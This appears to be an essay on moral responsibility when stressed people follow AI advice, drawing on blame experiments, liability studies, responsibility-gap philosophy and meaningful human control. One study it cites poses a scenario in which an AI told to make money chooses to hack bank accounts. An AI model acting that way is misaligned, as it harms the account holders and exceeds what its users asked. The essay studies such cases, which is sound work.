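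These findings are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. Leib and colleagues' evaluators gave less punishment to people who followed selfish advice than to people who had no adviser, and Longin's participants held a driver with an active assistant less responsible than a driver without one. The bank experiments compared the AI with a colleague, who can take a full share of the blame. An officer with an AI adviser can probably expect less blame than one who decides alone, and as much as or slightly more than one with a human adviser.

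Blame also depends on who chose the harmful act. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants stories in which a person and an AI together hacked bank accounts. Participants rated the person's blame and the AI's blame on separate scales.

| Story | Blame on the human | Blame on the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
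| Human tells AI to hack, and AI does it | 87 | 47 |
| Human tells AI to make money, and AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI tells human to hack, and human does it | 87 | 57 |
| AI tells human to make money, and human chooses hacking | 94 | 25 |

The third story is the closest to advice. The AI that proposed the crime got a good deal of blame, but the human who carried it out got much more. The human escaped most of the blame only when the AI both chose the method and acted, which is delegation rather than advice. Observers may blame a person less for an honest mistake than for a deliberate crime like this one. None of these experiments varied how rushed or frightened the person was, so they can't show whether observers make allowances for stress.

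A system can also leave a decision to a person but limit the options. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with seven seconds to respond to each. There were six possible actions, but an AI greyed out any it classified as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one. The drone crashed in the last emergency whatever the participant did.

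People with only one available action felt less responsible after the crash than people with two or six, who felt about equally responsible. The single-action group could have rejected the action, but that would not have saved the drone. They also chose faster and made fewer mistakes in the earlier rounds. The paper's abstract reports that restricting people's choices did not change how responsible they held the AI, but its results section reports a significant change.

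Faas and colleagues asked only the overseers, and investigators in an inquiry might be less forgiving of someone who had a "reject" button and did not press it.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over what happened, and that this protects the technology's reputation. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

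One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A blockage cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, and water drained from the core. The operators had no gauge that directly showed the water level, so they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

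Within two weeks of the accident, newspapers blamed human error, drawing on press releases from the plant's managers, the governor's office and the nuclear regulator. The presidential commission described systemic problems, but it also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. The operators did make the accident worse, but managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged equipment and had kept the plant running. Elish objects to accounts that trace an accident no further than the last person to touch the controls.

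Elish chose her cases because they illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often it happens. The bank experiments offer some support, since observers assigned more responsibility to a human than to the AI working with her when they didn't know who had made the error. But Carro and Lagnado found that people readily blame those less directly involved if they hear about them. When the story included a developer who had skipped safety tests, participants blamed the user less and the AI about the same. In another version, merely describing the AI as two components lowered the user's blame from 50 to 28. An operator may therefore be most at risk of blame when she is the only human the public knows about.

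However, a finding of human error does not always lead to punishment. The Vincennes inquiry traced the false report of a dive to the crew but cleared them of negligence. Whether people deserve the blame they get is a separate question.

### Doctors who override the machine

Doctors already worry about how a court would see their use of AI. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 interview study on psychiatry, one doctor asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" Some expected to be blamed even for the AI's mistakes, and some feared going against the AI when it marked a patient as a suicide risk. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, a clinician may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. It also reports that the body handling negligence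 claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how potential jurors would judge doctors who followed or rejected AI advice. They gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI recommended standard or nonstandard treatment, a doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with American laypeople and extended it to German physicians, because in some countries court-appointed experts decide such questions instead of jurors. Following the AI protected the doctor when the AI recommended standard care. When it recommended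 nonstandard care, whether the doctor followed the advice made no clear difference.

A doctor in these stories can defend her decision by saying that she gave standard care or that she did what the AI recommended. If the AI recommends standard care, accepting it gives her both defences and rejecting it leaves her with neither. If the AI recommends something unusual, she has one defence whichever way she decides. This would explain the results, and it means the first comparison can't show how much protection comes from the AI alone.

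In a separate set of experiments, mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed on a brain scan. About half sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed, and notably more did when the AI had found it (Medicine@Brown, 2025). When both had missed it, the share siding with the patient fell to a third if jurors were told how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

Jurors also consider the radiologist's own effort. In a follow-up, the AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist still missed it. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that jurors sided with the patient less often if the radiologist had read the scan twice with the AI's help than if they had read it once. The difference appears to be large, as Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes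 one group of jurors as almost 50 percent more likely to take a side than the other. The patient's injuries were equally severe in both versions, so jurors were judging how carefully the radiologist had worked as well as the result.

### When self-protection favours following

These findings suggest why a doctor might follow advice she doubts. *Defensive deference* is following advice to avoid blame. It is most tempting when rejecting right advice brings more blame than following wrong advice. This comparison assumes that a wrong decision always causes harm and a right one never does.

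| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **She follows it** | No harm and little blame | Harm, but the system shares the blame (F) |
| **She overrides it** | Harm after she ignored a correct warning (O) | No harm, and perhaps no credit |

F and O stand for how much blame she expects in the two bad outcomes. If a is the probability, in her own judgement, that the advice is right, she expects (1 − a) × F in blame from following it and a × O from overriding it. Following is safer for her when:

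a > F ÷ (F + O)

Suppose a doctor expects F units of blame for following wrong advice and O units for overriding right advice. If F and O are equal, she minimizes blame by following the advice whenever it is more likely right than wrong, which is also what she would do if she only wanted to be correct. If F is 20 and O is 60, she minimizes blame by following any advice with more than a 25 percent chance of being right. When she thinks the chance is 30 percent, she expects 14 units of blame for following the advice and 18 for overriding it, so she protects herself by doing what she believes is probably wrong for the patient.

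Nobody has measured F and O for a real profession. Leib and colleagues' evaluators spent 4.3 points punishing people who had followed advice to be selfish and about 6.1 punishing people who had been selfish against advice. If people were blamed for mistakes in the same ratio, the threshold would be about 41 percent. Fear of blame would then change a person's decision only when she was already close to undecided. The ratio could be much higher for a doctor who sent home a patient whom the software had marked as suicidal. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites a school therapist who found it hard to imagine letting someone go after a system had rated them high risk.

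The model may also explain why the threat of losing money did not clearly increase deference in Haduong and Smith's hotel-review experiment. Participants lost the same 80 cents for a wrong answer whether or not they had followed the AI, so F equalled O. They had a reason to be careful, but following the AI would not reduce the penalty if they were wrong.

F and O also depend on whether anyone will discover the mistake. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that a judge's error is visible only if she releases a defendant who then commits a crime or misses court. If she jails someone who would have done neither, nobody can find out. When a system recommends jail, F is therefore close to zero, and a judge who cares only about blame should follow the recommendation almost regardless of what she thinks. When it recommends release, following it is the risky choice, and she needs the recommendation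 to protect her from blame if the defendant commits a crime or misses court.

### Bail judges in Kentucky

A change in Kentucky law let Albright study whether recommendations have this effect on real judges. After an arrest, a court officer telephoned a judge, described the case and could report whether a checklist rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. The judge then decided within minutes whether the defendant had to pay to leave jail. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without payment for everyone rated low or moderate risk, but the checklist stayed the same. Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

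In Albright's model, a judge compares two costs to her own reputation:

- Release without payment costs her p × m, where p is the chance that the defendant misbehaves and m is the blame if he does.
- Demanding money costs her q × d, where q is the chance that he can't pay and stays in jail, and d is the criticism for jailing him.

She demands money when p × m is greater than q × d. With q at 0.5, d at 2 and m at 10, she demands money from anyone whose risk she puts above 10 percent. If the recommendation halves m to 5, because she can say she followed it, the threshold rises to 20 percent. She now releases a defendant whose risk she puts at 15 percent, although she has learned nothing new about him.

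After the new law, release without payment became about 50 percent more common among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could already get the risk ratings before the law, which suggests that the recommendations did more than inform them. Part of the increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored the ratings, because the law also required judges to consider them. Albright estimates that judges had already used the ratings in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the rest, she attributes an increase of 30 to 40 percent to the recommendation itself, among defendants just below the high-risk cut-off. Release also rose by about 15 percentage points among people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, whom judges could easily have recognised as low risk without a checklist.

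This is good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information, but weaker evidence that fear of blame is the reason, because Albright did not measure what judges feared. The recommendation came from the state legislature, and some judges may simply have thought they ought to respect it. The blame explanation has some anecdotal support. Judges in New York told courts that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Albright also cites a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that judges become harsher after police arrest an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. The arrest gives a judge no information about the person in front of her, but it may remind her how newspapers would cover a mistake.

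### The school in Minab

An American strike on a girls' school in Minab killed about 120 children on the first day of the war with Iran. US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to press reports described by O'Connor in Newsweek (November 2026). Palantir, which makes the Maven software, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part Claude had played, if any (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026).

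The officials' three explanations implicate different people. If the intelligence was out of date, the fault may lie with whoever maintained the target records, and an officer who carefully checked a recommendation against those records could still have approved the strike. If someone ignored a warning, the blame depends on who received it and whether they had the power to stop the attack. If the cause was reliance on AI, the fault may lie with the officers who approved the target or the commanders who set the pace. The companies' statements draw attention away from the software, as Elish would predict, but they could be correct.

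The deaths and Maven's use in the wider campaign are much better established than any link between the two. Public reports do not establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target, what the person who approved the strike saw on the screen, or how long they had to look. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether an operator followed wrong advice, overrode correct advice or received no AI advice about the school.

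Other officers will guess whom or what the investigators will blame before the investigation ends. An officer who expects them to blame whoever approved the strike has a reason to check the next target longer, or to refuse it. If she expects them to blame the data instead, she has less reason to change anything, and she may still have to answer to her commander if she lets a real target escape.

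## Whether a stressed person who follows AI advice is morally responsible

An inquiry can wrongly clear or wrongly blame an officer. Judging whether its verdict is right requires an account of when people are morally responsible for what they do, and of whether stress or AI advice changes that.

Suppose a targeting system marks a delivery driver as a militant because he bought a second-hand phone from one. The file behind the recommendation gives the date of the sale, which would reveal the mistake. Lieutenant Hale has ten minutes to decide, but she approves the strike after 20 seconds without opening the file. Suppose instead that the recommendation goes to Lieutenant Moss, who has only 20 seconds, too little time to open the file. She also approves the strike, and the driver dies in both cases. Hale and Moss are equally frightened and have had the same training, and either could have refused.

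### Control and knowledge

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually accept two conditions for moral responsibility. The control condition requires that the person had enough control over what she did. The epistemic condition requires that she knew enough about it, which may include knowing the nature of the action, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives.

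In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John's mistake was innocent, he isn't to blame for her injury. Hale and Moss also misunderstood what they were doing, since both thought they were killing a militant.

The argument for excusing them goes like this:

1. A person is fully responsible for a wrongful act only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about it.
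2. Acute stress can take away some of that control.
3. Advice that gives no reasons can leave her without some of that knowledge.
4. So a stressed person who follows wrong advice of this kind is at most partly responsible.

As they stand, the premises about what stress and opaque advice *can* do don't support a conclusion about every stressed person who follows such advice. Excusing Hale would require showing that, through no fault of her own, stress actually reduced her control or she lacked knowledge she needed.

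"At most partly" is the right kind of conclusion, though, because excuses come in degrees, as Isserow (2024) points out in *Situational Dependence and Blame's Arrow*. An excuse differs from a justification, which shows that the act wasn't wrong, and from an exemption, which applies to people who lack the capacities that responsibility requires, such as young children. Fear doesn't leave a trained officer without those capacities in the way a young child is, so stress could at most excuse her.

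### How much control stress takes away

Isserow imagines a dog-walker whose boss phones and threatens to fire her. She has a mild panic attack and hurries off, leaving the dog's mess on a neighbour's lawn. Her control is reduced but not gone, so she has a partial excuse. Isserow distinguishes such cases from weakness of will. Someone who loses control means to do the right thing but finds it extremely hard, while a weak-willed person gives in to temptation. Hale has a partial excuse if she was trying to make herself open the file and panic got in the way, but probably not if she just wanted the decision over with.

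Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, propose a way to compare degrees of control, building on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who understand control as the ability to recognise reasons and act on them. In Coates and Swenson's example, Marcia is depressed and breaks a promise to collect a friend from the airport. Thomas breaks the same promise because he wants to watch a film. Either would have left home for a million dollars or to escape a fire, so both had the minimum control that responsibility requires. But Marcia seems less to blame. Coates and Swenson explain this by comparing how much the situation would have to change before each of them acted on a good reason to go. The more it would have to change, the less control the person had.

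Under this test, Hale's control over her approval of the strike depends on what would have stopped her. She had a good deal of control if she would have held fire when a child walked into the picture, but much less if only a shouted order would have stopped her. To have that control, she also had to be able to notice the child, and the effects of stress on attention and working memory could matter here.

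The laboratory evidence suggests that stress removes only part of this control. In the dilemma experiments, stress changed only a few answers per person, and a changed answer isn't necessarily less controlled. A better experiment would give stressed people stronger and stronger reasons against an action and record when they stopped, but nobody seems to have done this. Real combat may also impair people far more than giving a speech to a panel does. Some evidence suggests that stress makes people more reluctant to act, which would help to excuse a medic who froze but would do little to excuse an officer who approved a strike.

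How much other people blame a stressed person is a poor guide to how much the stress excuses her. Isserow cites an experiment in which people imagined a car accident in good or bad driving conditions. When they imagined being the driver, they were more likely to blame the situation if conditions were bad, but when they imagined somebody else driving, they blamed the driver whatever the conditions. Isserow notes that a 2006 meta-analysis found less support for this asymmetry overall than earlier work had, but it holds up better for bad behaviour, the kind at issue here. An officer's critics may therefore overlook a real excuse, and she may be too quick to excuse herself.

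### What the officers could have known

An officer who can't see why a system marked a man may still know how often the system is wrong. The officers who used Lavender, for example, reportedly knew about its 10 percent error rate. Someone who approves 100 names from a system with that error rate should expect about ten of them to be mistakes. She can't tell which ten, but she knows the risk she is taking with each person's life.

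Philosophers disagree about whether knowing of a risk is enough for blame. Some hold that to be blameworthy, a person must believe that her act is wrong, all things considered. The encyclopedia describes a reply by Alexander Guerrero, who argues that a person can be blameworthy for an act she admits may well be wrong, because uncertainty about serious harm is itself a reason for restraint. That seems right for killing, since a hunter who fires into a bush can't excuse himself by saying he wasn't sure a person was behind it.

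So the premise about opaque advice is weaker than it looks. It is strongest when somebody has misled the officer about the system's accuracy. *Aided Decision Processes in Dynamic Events* (2025) describes an experiment in which people relied on a decision aid according to how accurate they thought it was, which wasn't necessarily its actual accuracy. If Hale's superiors had told her the system was almost never wrong, and she had no reason to doubt them, her ignorance would excuse her much more and they would bear much of the blame.

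Moss's lack of time excuses her for not reading the file, but it doesn't automatically excuse her for approving the strike, because she could have refused. If the driver seemed to be seconds away from attacking a convoy, people could have died while she waited, and a careful person might have approved on a 90 percent chance that the system was right. But if he was asleep at home and the deadline came from a daily quota, refusing would have done little harm. Moss would then have approved killing a man knowing that she hadn't checked who he was. She would still be less blameworthy than Hale, who could easily have found the answer, and the person who set the quota would share the blame.

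The contents of the file matter too. If it had contained the same error as the recommendation, Hale would still be at fault for not reading it. But she could fairly say that a careful officer would have killed the driver as well, so it would be harder to blame her for his death.

### When ignorance is no excuse

Hale can say that she didn't know the man was a driver, but the obvious reply is that she should have known. Philosophers call such ignorance culpable, and most think that it doesn't excuse a person, at least not completely. Holly Smith calls the act or omission that leaves someone ignorant a "benighting act". Hale's benighting act was not opening the file.

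But was Hale to blame for leaving it closed? Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have an argument that challenges much of the blame people ordinarily assign. According to the encyclopedia, they hold that ignorance is culpable only if it comes from an earlier act for which the person is to blame. If the person didn't realise that act was wrong either, the blame for it must come from a still earlier one, and so on back to something they did while consciously believing they ought not to. On this view, Hale is to blame if she thought "I should open this" and didn't, but not if the thought never occurred to her and no earlier act that she believed was wrong explains why.

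This seems far too lenient, since the most careless officers would be the easiest to excuse. There are several ways to resist it:

- Hale may have known that she should check without thinking about it at that moment. Her training told her so, and people act against beliefs that they aren't consciously considering all the time.
- Her ignorance may be culpable because it came from a vice such as laziness or overconfidence, whether or not she saw it as one. William FitzPatrick defends this view with the case of a ruthless businessman who sincerely thinks his methods are acceptable.
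- She may be to blame because she had the capacity to think of checking and didn't use it. Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, argues that the Zimmerman-style view assumes too narrow an idea of control.

Neil Levy objects to FitzPatrick that one can't reasonably expect people to do what they believe they have no reason to do. This objection is serious for AI advice, because an officer who has approved 500 recommendations without hearing of a mistake may sincerely see no point in opening the next file. But if nobody tells her when a strike kills the wrong person, the lack of reported mistakes is weak evidence that the recommendations are accurate, and she may be able to realise that.

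For Hale, the appeal to her training is enough. It doesn't depend on any controversial theory of vices or capacities, and an officer who has learned to verify targets can hardly claim she didn't know that verifying them mattered. The capacity view is more useful for judging how far stress excuses her. If fear made it very hard for Hale to think of the file, she had less capacity to avoid her mistake and so deserves less blame.

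### Tracing the fault to an earlier choice

Sometimes a person lacks control or knowledge when she acts but is responsible for having got into that state. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but he could have avoided drinking. Isserow gives the example of a driver who is putting on lipstick, so she doesn't notice a child and injures the child. Philosophers call this kind of explanation tracing because it traces responsibility back to an earlier choice.

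Suppose that in January Moss skipped a briefing on the system's known errors, including those involving second-hand phones. In June she is frightened and rushed, and has no chance to learn about them. If attending the briefing would have led her to refuse the strike, she may be responsible for the driver's death because she skipped it.

The philosopher Manuel Vargas has pointed out a problem for tracing, which is that in many cases that seem to suit it, the person couldn't have foreseen at the earlier time what would happen. Moss had no idea in January that she would kill this man. Timpe (2011) replies in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* that the problem is much less serious once we look closely at what the knowledge condition requires. Few cases of tracing would succeed if Moss had to foresee this particular kind of error, but many would if it's enough that she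 could foresee someone being harmed because she didn't understand the system. The second, more general requirement is more plausible, since a drunk driver can be responsible for a crash without having foreseen which street it would happen on.

Under tracing, a person can also be blamed for an earlier decision to always defer to the AI. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) that someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin for the outcome. An officer who decides in advance to approve whatever the system recommends is in a similar position. She is responsible for that decision, though it may be sensible if the system is much more reliable than she is.

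Some policies of deferring to a machine are reasonable. Pilots normally follow their aircraft's collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency, although they can override it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the view that a pilot's main duty comes earlier, when he should check that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked but didn't, and later can't avoid a collision, he is responsible because of that earlier failure. But he can't inspect everything himself. He relies on engineers, mechanics and inspectors, and if one of them did the job badly, the fault may be theirs.

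The same is true of Moss if nobody offered her a briefing. In that case, someone else decided that officers would get 20 seconds and no training. *Doing AI* (Meyer, 2024) describes how many human decisions precede a piece of machine advice, including whether to use a machine for the task at all, which data to use and what to do with the output. Any of these decisions could have caused the error about the phone, but that doesn't make everyone who took part blameworthy. An engineer who warned that the system couldn't handle resold phones has a much better defence than a commander who ignored the warning.

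### When nobody seems to be at fault

But suppose everyone behaved well. Moss had to decide at once, the commander had good reason to trust the system, and the engineers had tested it thoroughly. The system had learned its rule about phones from data, and nobody could reasonably have predicted the error. Then perhaps nobody deserves blame for the driver's death.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a problem that became known as the responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) summarises the argument. People normally trace a machine's errors to its designers, owners or operators, who control how it works. A machine that learns from experience may act in ways they did not choose and could not foresee, so it no longer seems right to hold them responsible. Society then has to accept harms for which nobody is responsible or do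 without the machines. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the killing, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

Matthias and Sparrow were writing about machines that act on their own, whereas Moss made a choice. But if she had no real opportunity to do anything except approve, that difference may not matter much. A better reply to them is that people can be responsible for a risk without being able to predict each error. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog distinguishes commanders who know that a weapon will commit war crimes from those who don't know that it could. If they know, there is no responsibility gap. A commander who deploys a system with a known error rate of 10 percent is much closer to knowing than to not knowing, even if he couldn't have predicted that the driver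 would be one of its victims. There is a gap only if the people who deployed the system neither knew nor should have known about the danger, and such cases will become rarer as these systems build up a record.

Daniel Tigard denies even that gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). As Danaher reports his argument, there is no gap if we can trace responsibility for the harm to a person. If we can't, and it isn't appropriate to blame the machine either, then nobody ought to be blamed and it is a mistake to demand someone to blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also concludes that autonomous AI causes no responsibility gap.

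Tigard seems right that a wish to blame somebody doesn't make anyone blameworthy. But Matthias and Sparrow can accept this and still say that something has gone wrong. If a soldier had picked out the driver without a machine, one could usually have examined someone's judgement and perhaps condemned it. An army that replaces such people with a system nobody could have judged has changed who can be held responsible for its killings. One can object to that change without blaming an innocent officer.

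Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that harms caused by AI leave too many people responsible rather than too few. He means a kind of responsibility he calls strict moral answerability. A person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if she did everything she should have. In an example he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and called it bad luck. He owes the parents an account of what happened.

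By that standard Moss is answerable to the dead man's family, and the commander and some of the engineers probably are too. Kiener admits that most philosophers don't recognise this as a real form of moral responsibility. David Shoemaker, for instance, says the lorry driver isn't answerable, because the accident reflects nothing about his judgement. Kiener's view also mostly doesn't answer Sparrow's worry, if that worry was about blame. But on his view Moss would owe the family something even if nobody was at fault, and an official finding that she followed procedure wouldn't provide it.

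In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, Schwarz (2026) makes a similar point about war in general. She traces the word "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return, and takes it to be a relation between people in which one answers to those affected by one's actions, which means treating them as human beings and not as data points. She criticizes work on "responsible AI" for focusing mostly on how to make systems comply with the law, although a lawful act can still be wrong.

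One objection to Schwarz's account is that the law also protects people like the driver. Rules that require soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants are also easier to follow under stress than a general call to see the humanity of everyone affected. Schwarz's account also leaves unclear whether Hale is more to blame than Moss, or by how much. But it does explain why complying with the law doesn't settle whether someone is morally responsible. Both officers would have complied with a rule that required only that a human approve each strike, even though neither had found out anything about the man they killed.

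Some of these disagreements are about responsibility itself rather than machines. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the debate repeats older ones, particularly over the importance of reactions such as resentment. When someone owes an explanation for a decision but no one deserves resentment for it, people who think responsibility is mainly about resentment will see a gap, while those who think it is about explanation will not.

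### Whether some gaps are welcome

Danaher thinks it is sometimes good if nobody is responsible. He starts from tragic choices, in which no decision can satisfy every moral obligation. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients has to fail one of them. She can tell herself that the choice wasn't tragic, which is an illusion. She can take responsibility and live with the guilt, and perhaps with the kind of unfair blame that Elish describes with the term "moral crumple zone". Or she can delegate the choice. Delegating it to another person passes the distress on to them, whereas a machine feels none. Danaher argues that people get this benefit only if they accept that nobody is responsible for the machine's choice.

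Ezio Di Nucci objects that people can't get rid of responsibility by delegating. If a hospital's managers would be responsible for dividing a budget between treatments themselves, he sees no reason to hold them less responsible for letting a machine divide it. Danaher accepts that they are responsible for the decision to delegate, but argues that this decision can be entirely justified even when every way of dividing the money wrongs someone, much as two farmers may be right to let an arbitrator settle a dispute over a field. He also thinks that people shouldn't be held responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice in the first place, because it is unfair to punish someone for failing to do the impossible.

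If that last reply is right and the managers wouldn't have deserved blame for making the choice themselves, there is no blameworthiness for the machine to remove. It does benefit them by sparing them guilt and accusations they don't deserve. This changes how people feel and whom they blame, but not who is morally responsible.

Another risk is that people will call a choice tragic when it is merely embarrassing or expensive. Critics have accused Facebook of something similar, which they call agency laundering. After its advertising system helped advertisers reach antisemites, the company pointed to the algorithm's complexity, although it controlled the system and profited from it. Danaher responds that before people delegate a choice, they should openly discuss whether it is really tragic and whether the benefits of delegating outweigh what is lost.

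Even if Danaher is right, his argument doesn't apply to Hale or Moss, because he defends delegating decisions and they made this one themselves. The strike also wasn't a tragic choice. No obligation required anyone to kill a delivery driver, and the officers killed him because they had a fact wrong. The argument applies better to the doctor, but only if she hands the choice over to the AI. If she reads a recommendation and then decides, she still has to choose between her patients.

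### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want to prevent responsibility gaps by designing systems for "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners support the idea but few define it. They argue that such control takes more than putting a person in the loop. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but she may lack the information, options or mental capacity to respond properly.

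Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires the whole system, including its operators, to respond to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people. If the presence of children at the target is a reason to call off a strike, the system must detect them and call it off. The system must also respond to the right features of the world. They describe a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was only detecting snow in the background. The targeting system made a similar error when it responded to the phone rather than the man carrying it.

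The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Suppose the programmers know that the system performs badly with resold phones but assume that commanders will deal with the problem, while the commanders accept responsibility for strikes but overestimate the system. Each group meets only half of the condition, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap.

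The fall in felt responsibility in the Belgian experiments therefore has some moral importance. Feeling less responsible doesn't make anyone less responsible, but a commander who no longer sees a system's effects as her own would fail the second part of the condition. The cadets in those experiments still rated their responsibility high, so they were far from failing it.

One difficulty is deciding whose reasons the system should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who deliberately uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful control over it, because the weapon does what she wants. This control makes it possible to hold someone responsible but doesn't make the attack right. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, also finds an ambiguity in the framework and tries to resolve it so designers can apply it more easily.

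A more important limitation for people who take advice is that a well-informed commander could satisfy the tracing condition while Moss, who presses the button, understands almost nothing about the system. Someone other than Moss would then be mainly or wholly responsible for the strike. A government could therefore keep a promise of meaningful human control in this sense even if the person who approves each strike isn't making a decision of her own.

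### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much the person contributes. They measure causal responsibility, which they distinguish from moral responsibility and from the duties that go with a role. The measure uses entropy, which expresses how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. For a system that classifies an object and leaves the decision to a person, the formula is:

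Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the action, such as firing or holding fire, and Y is the machine's classification. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before one knows the classification, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The score is the share of the uncertainty that the classification doesn't remove. It is 0 if the classification completely determines the action and 1 if the two are unrelated. For more complicated systems, the formula covers everything the machine does, from collecting information to selecting an action.

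Suppose the machine recommends firing half the time, and an officer follows it 90 percent of the time whichever way it advises. She then also fires half the time, so H(Z) is 1. Once one knows the recommendation, there is a 90 percent chance that she followed it and a 10 percent chance that she didn't:

H(Z|Y) = −0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 ≈ 0.47

Her score is 0.47 ÷ 1, or 0.47. The table gives the scores for other rates.

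| How often she follows the machine | Score |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a simplified weapon whose operator has the final say and makes the best possible use of the machine's output. When the machine was more than twice as good as she was at telling targets from other objects, her score fell below 0.2. When the two were equally good, it was between about 0.4 and 0.8, and higher if both were poor. It made no difference whether she had to approve each attack or could only stop it, because the model doesn't include time. They conclude that demanding a human in the loop can be misleading, since she may have very little influence on the outcome.

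That is a useful warning about policy, but a low score doesn't show that someone failed to think. An officer might open every file, study the video and reach her own view before she looks at the recommendation. If she and the machine are both very accurate, they might agree 99 percent of the time, and she would score 0.08. An officer who approves almost everything without looking could get the same score. The score is also an incomplete measure of causal influence, because the careful officer would have made nearly all the same decisions without the machine. It measures how well the machine's output predicts her decisions, and the output can predict them well simply because both are based on the same evidence.

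A high score can be just as misleading. An officer who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 1, the maximum, although she had exercised no judgement. So would one who was so frightened that she pressed the buttons at random. But someone who always did the opposite of what the machine recommended would score 0, because its recommendations would predict her actions perfectly. Douer and Meyer leave stress, workload and fatigue out of their model.

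The score is also an average over many decisions, so it can't be used to determine who was responsible for the driver's death. Hale and Moss might have identical scores over a year of similar work. To judge them, an investigator would have to find out what each could have looked at before she approved the strike, and whether she tried to look at it.

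## Moral understanding and the loss of moral skill

Hale and Moss followed wrong advice, but following right advice may also do harm. Suppose a doctor follows her hospital AI's recommendation to give the last intensive-care bed to a patient with pneumonia rather than one with a failing heart, and this is the right choice. If she can't say why it was right, she may lack moral understanding. After ten years of working this way, she may also lose the skill of making such choices herself. These worries are separate, because a skilled doctor who defers once for lack of time loses no skill, even if she never learns the reasons for that decision.

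### Acting rightly on someone else's word

Many philosophers find it odd to learn that an act is wrong simply by being told so, even by someone reliable, though few would criticize a doctor for trusting a laboratory's blood results. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) surveys the possible explanations. There may be no moral knowledge to pass on, or people may be unable to pass it on by telling. Trusting such testimony may damage one's character. Another explanation, the one most associated with Hills, is that people should try to gain moral understanding and judge by that instead.

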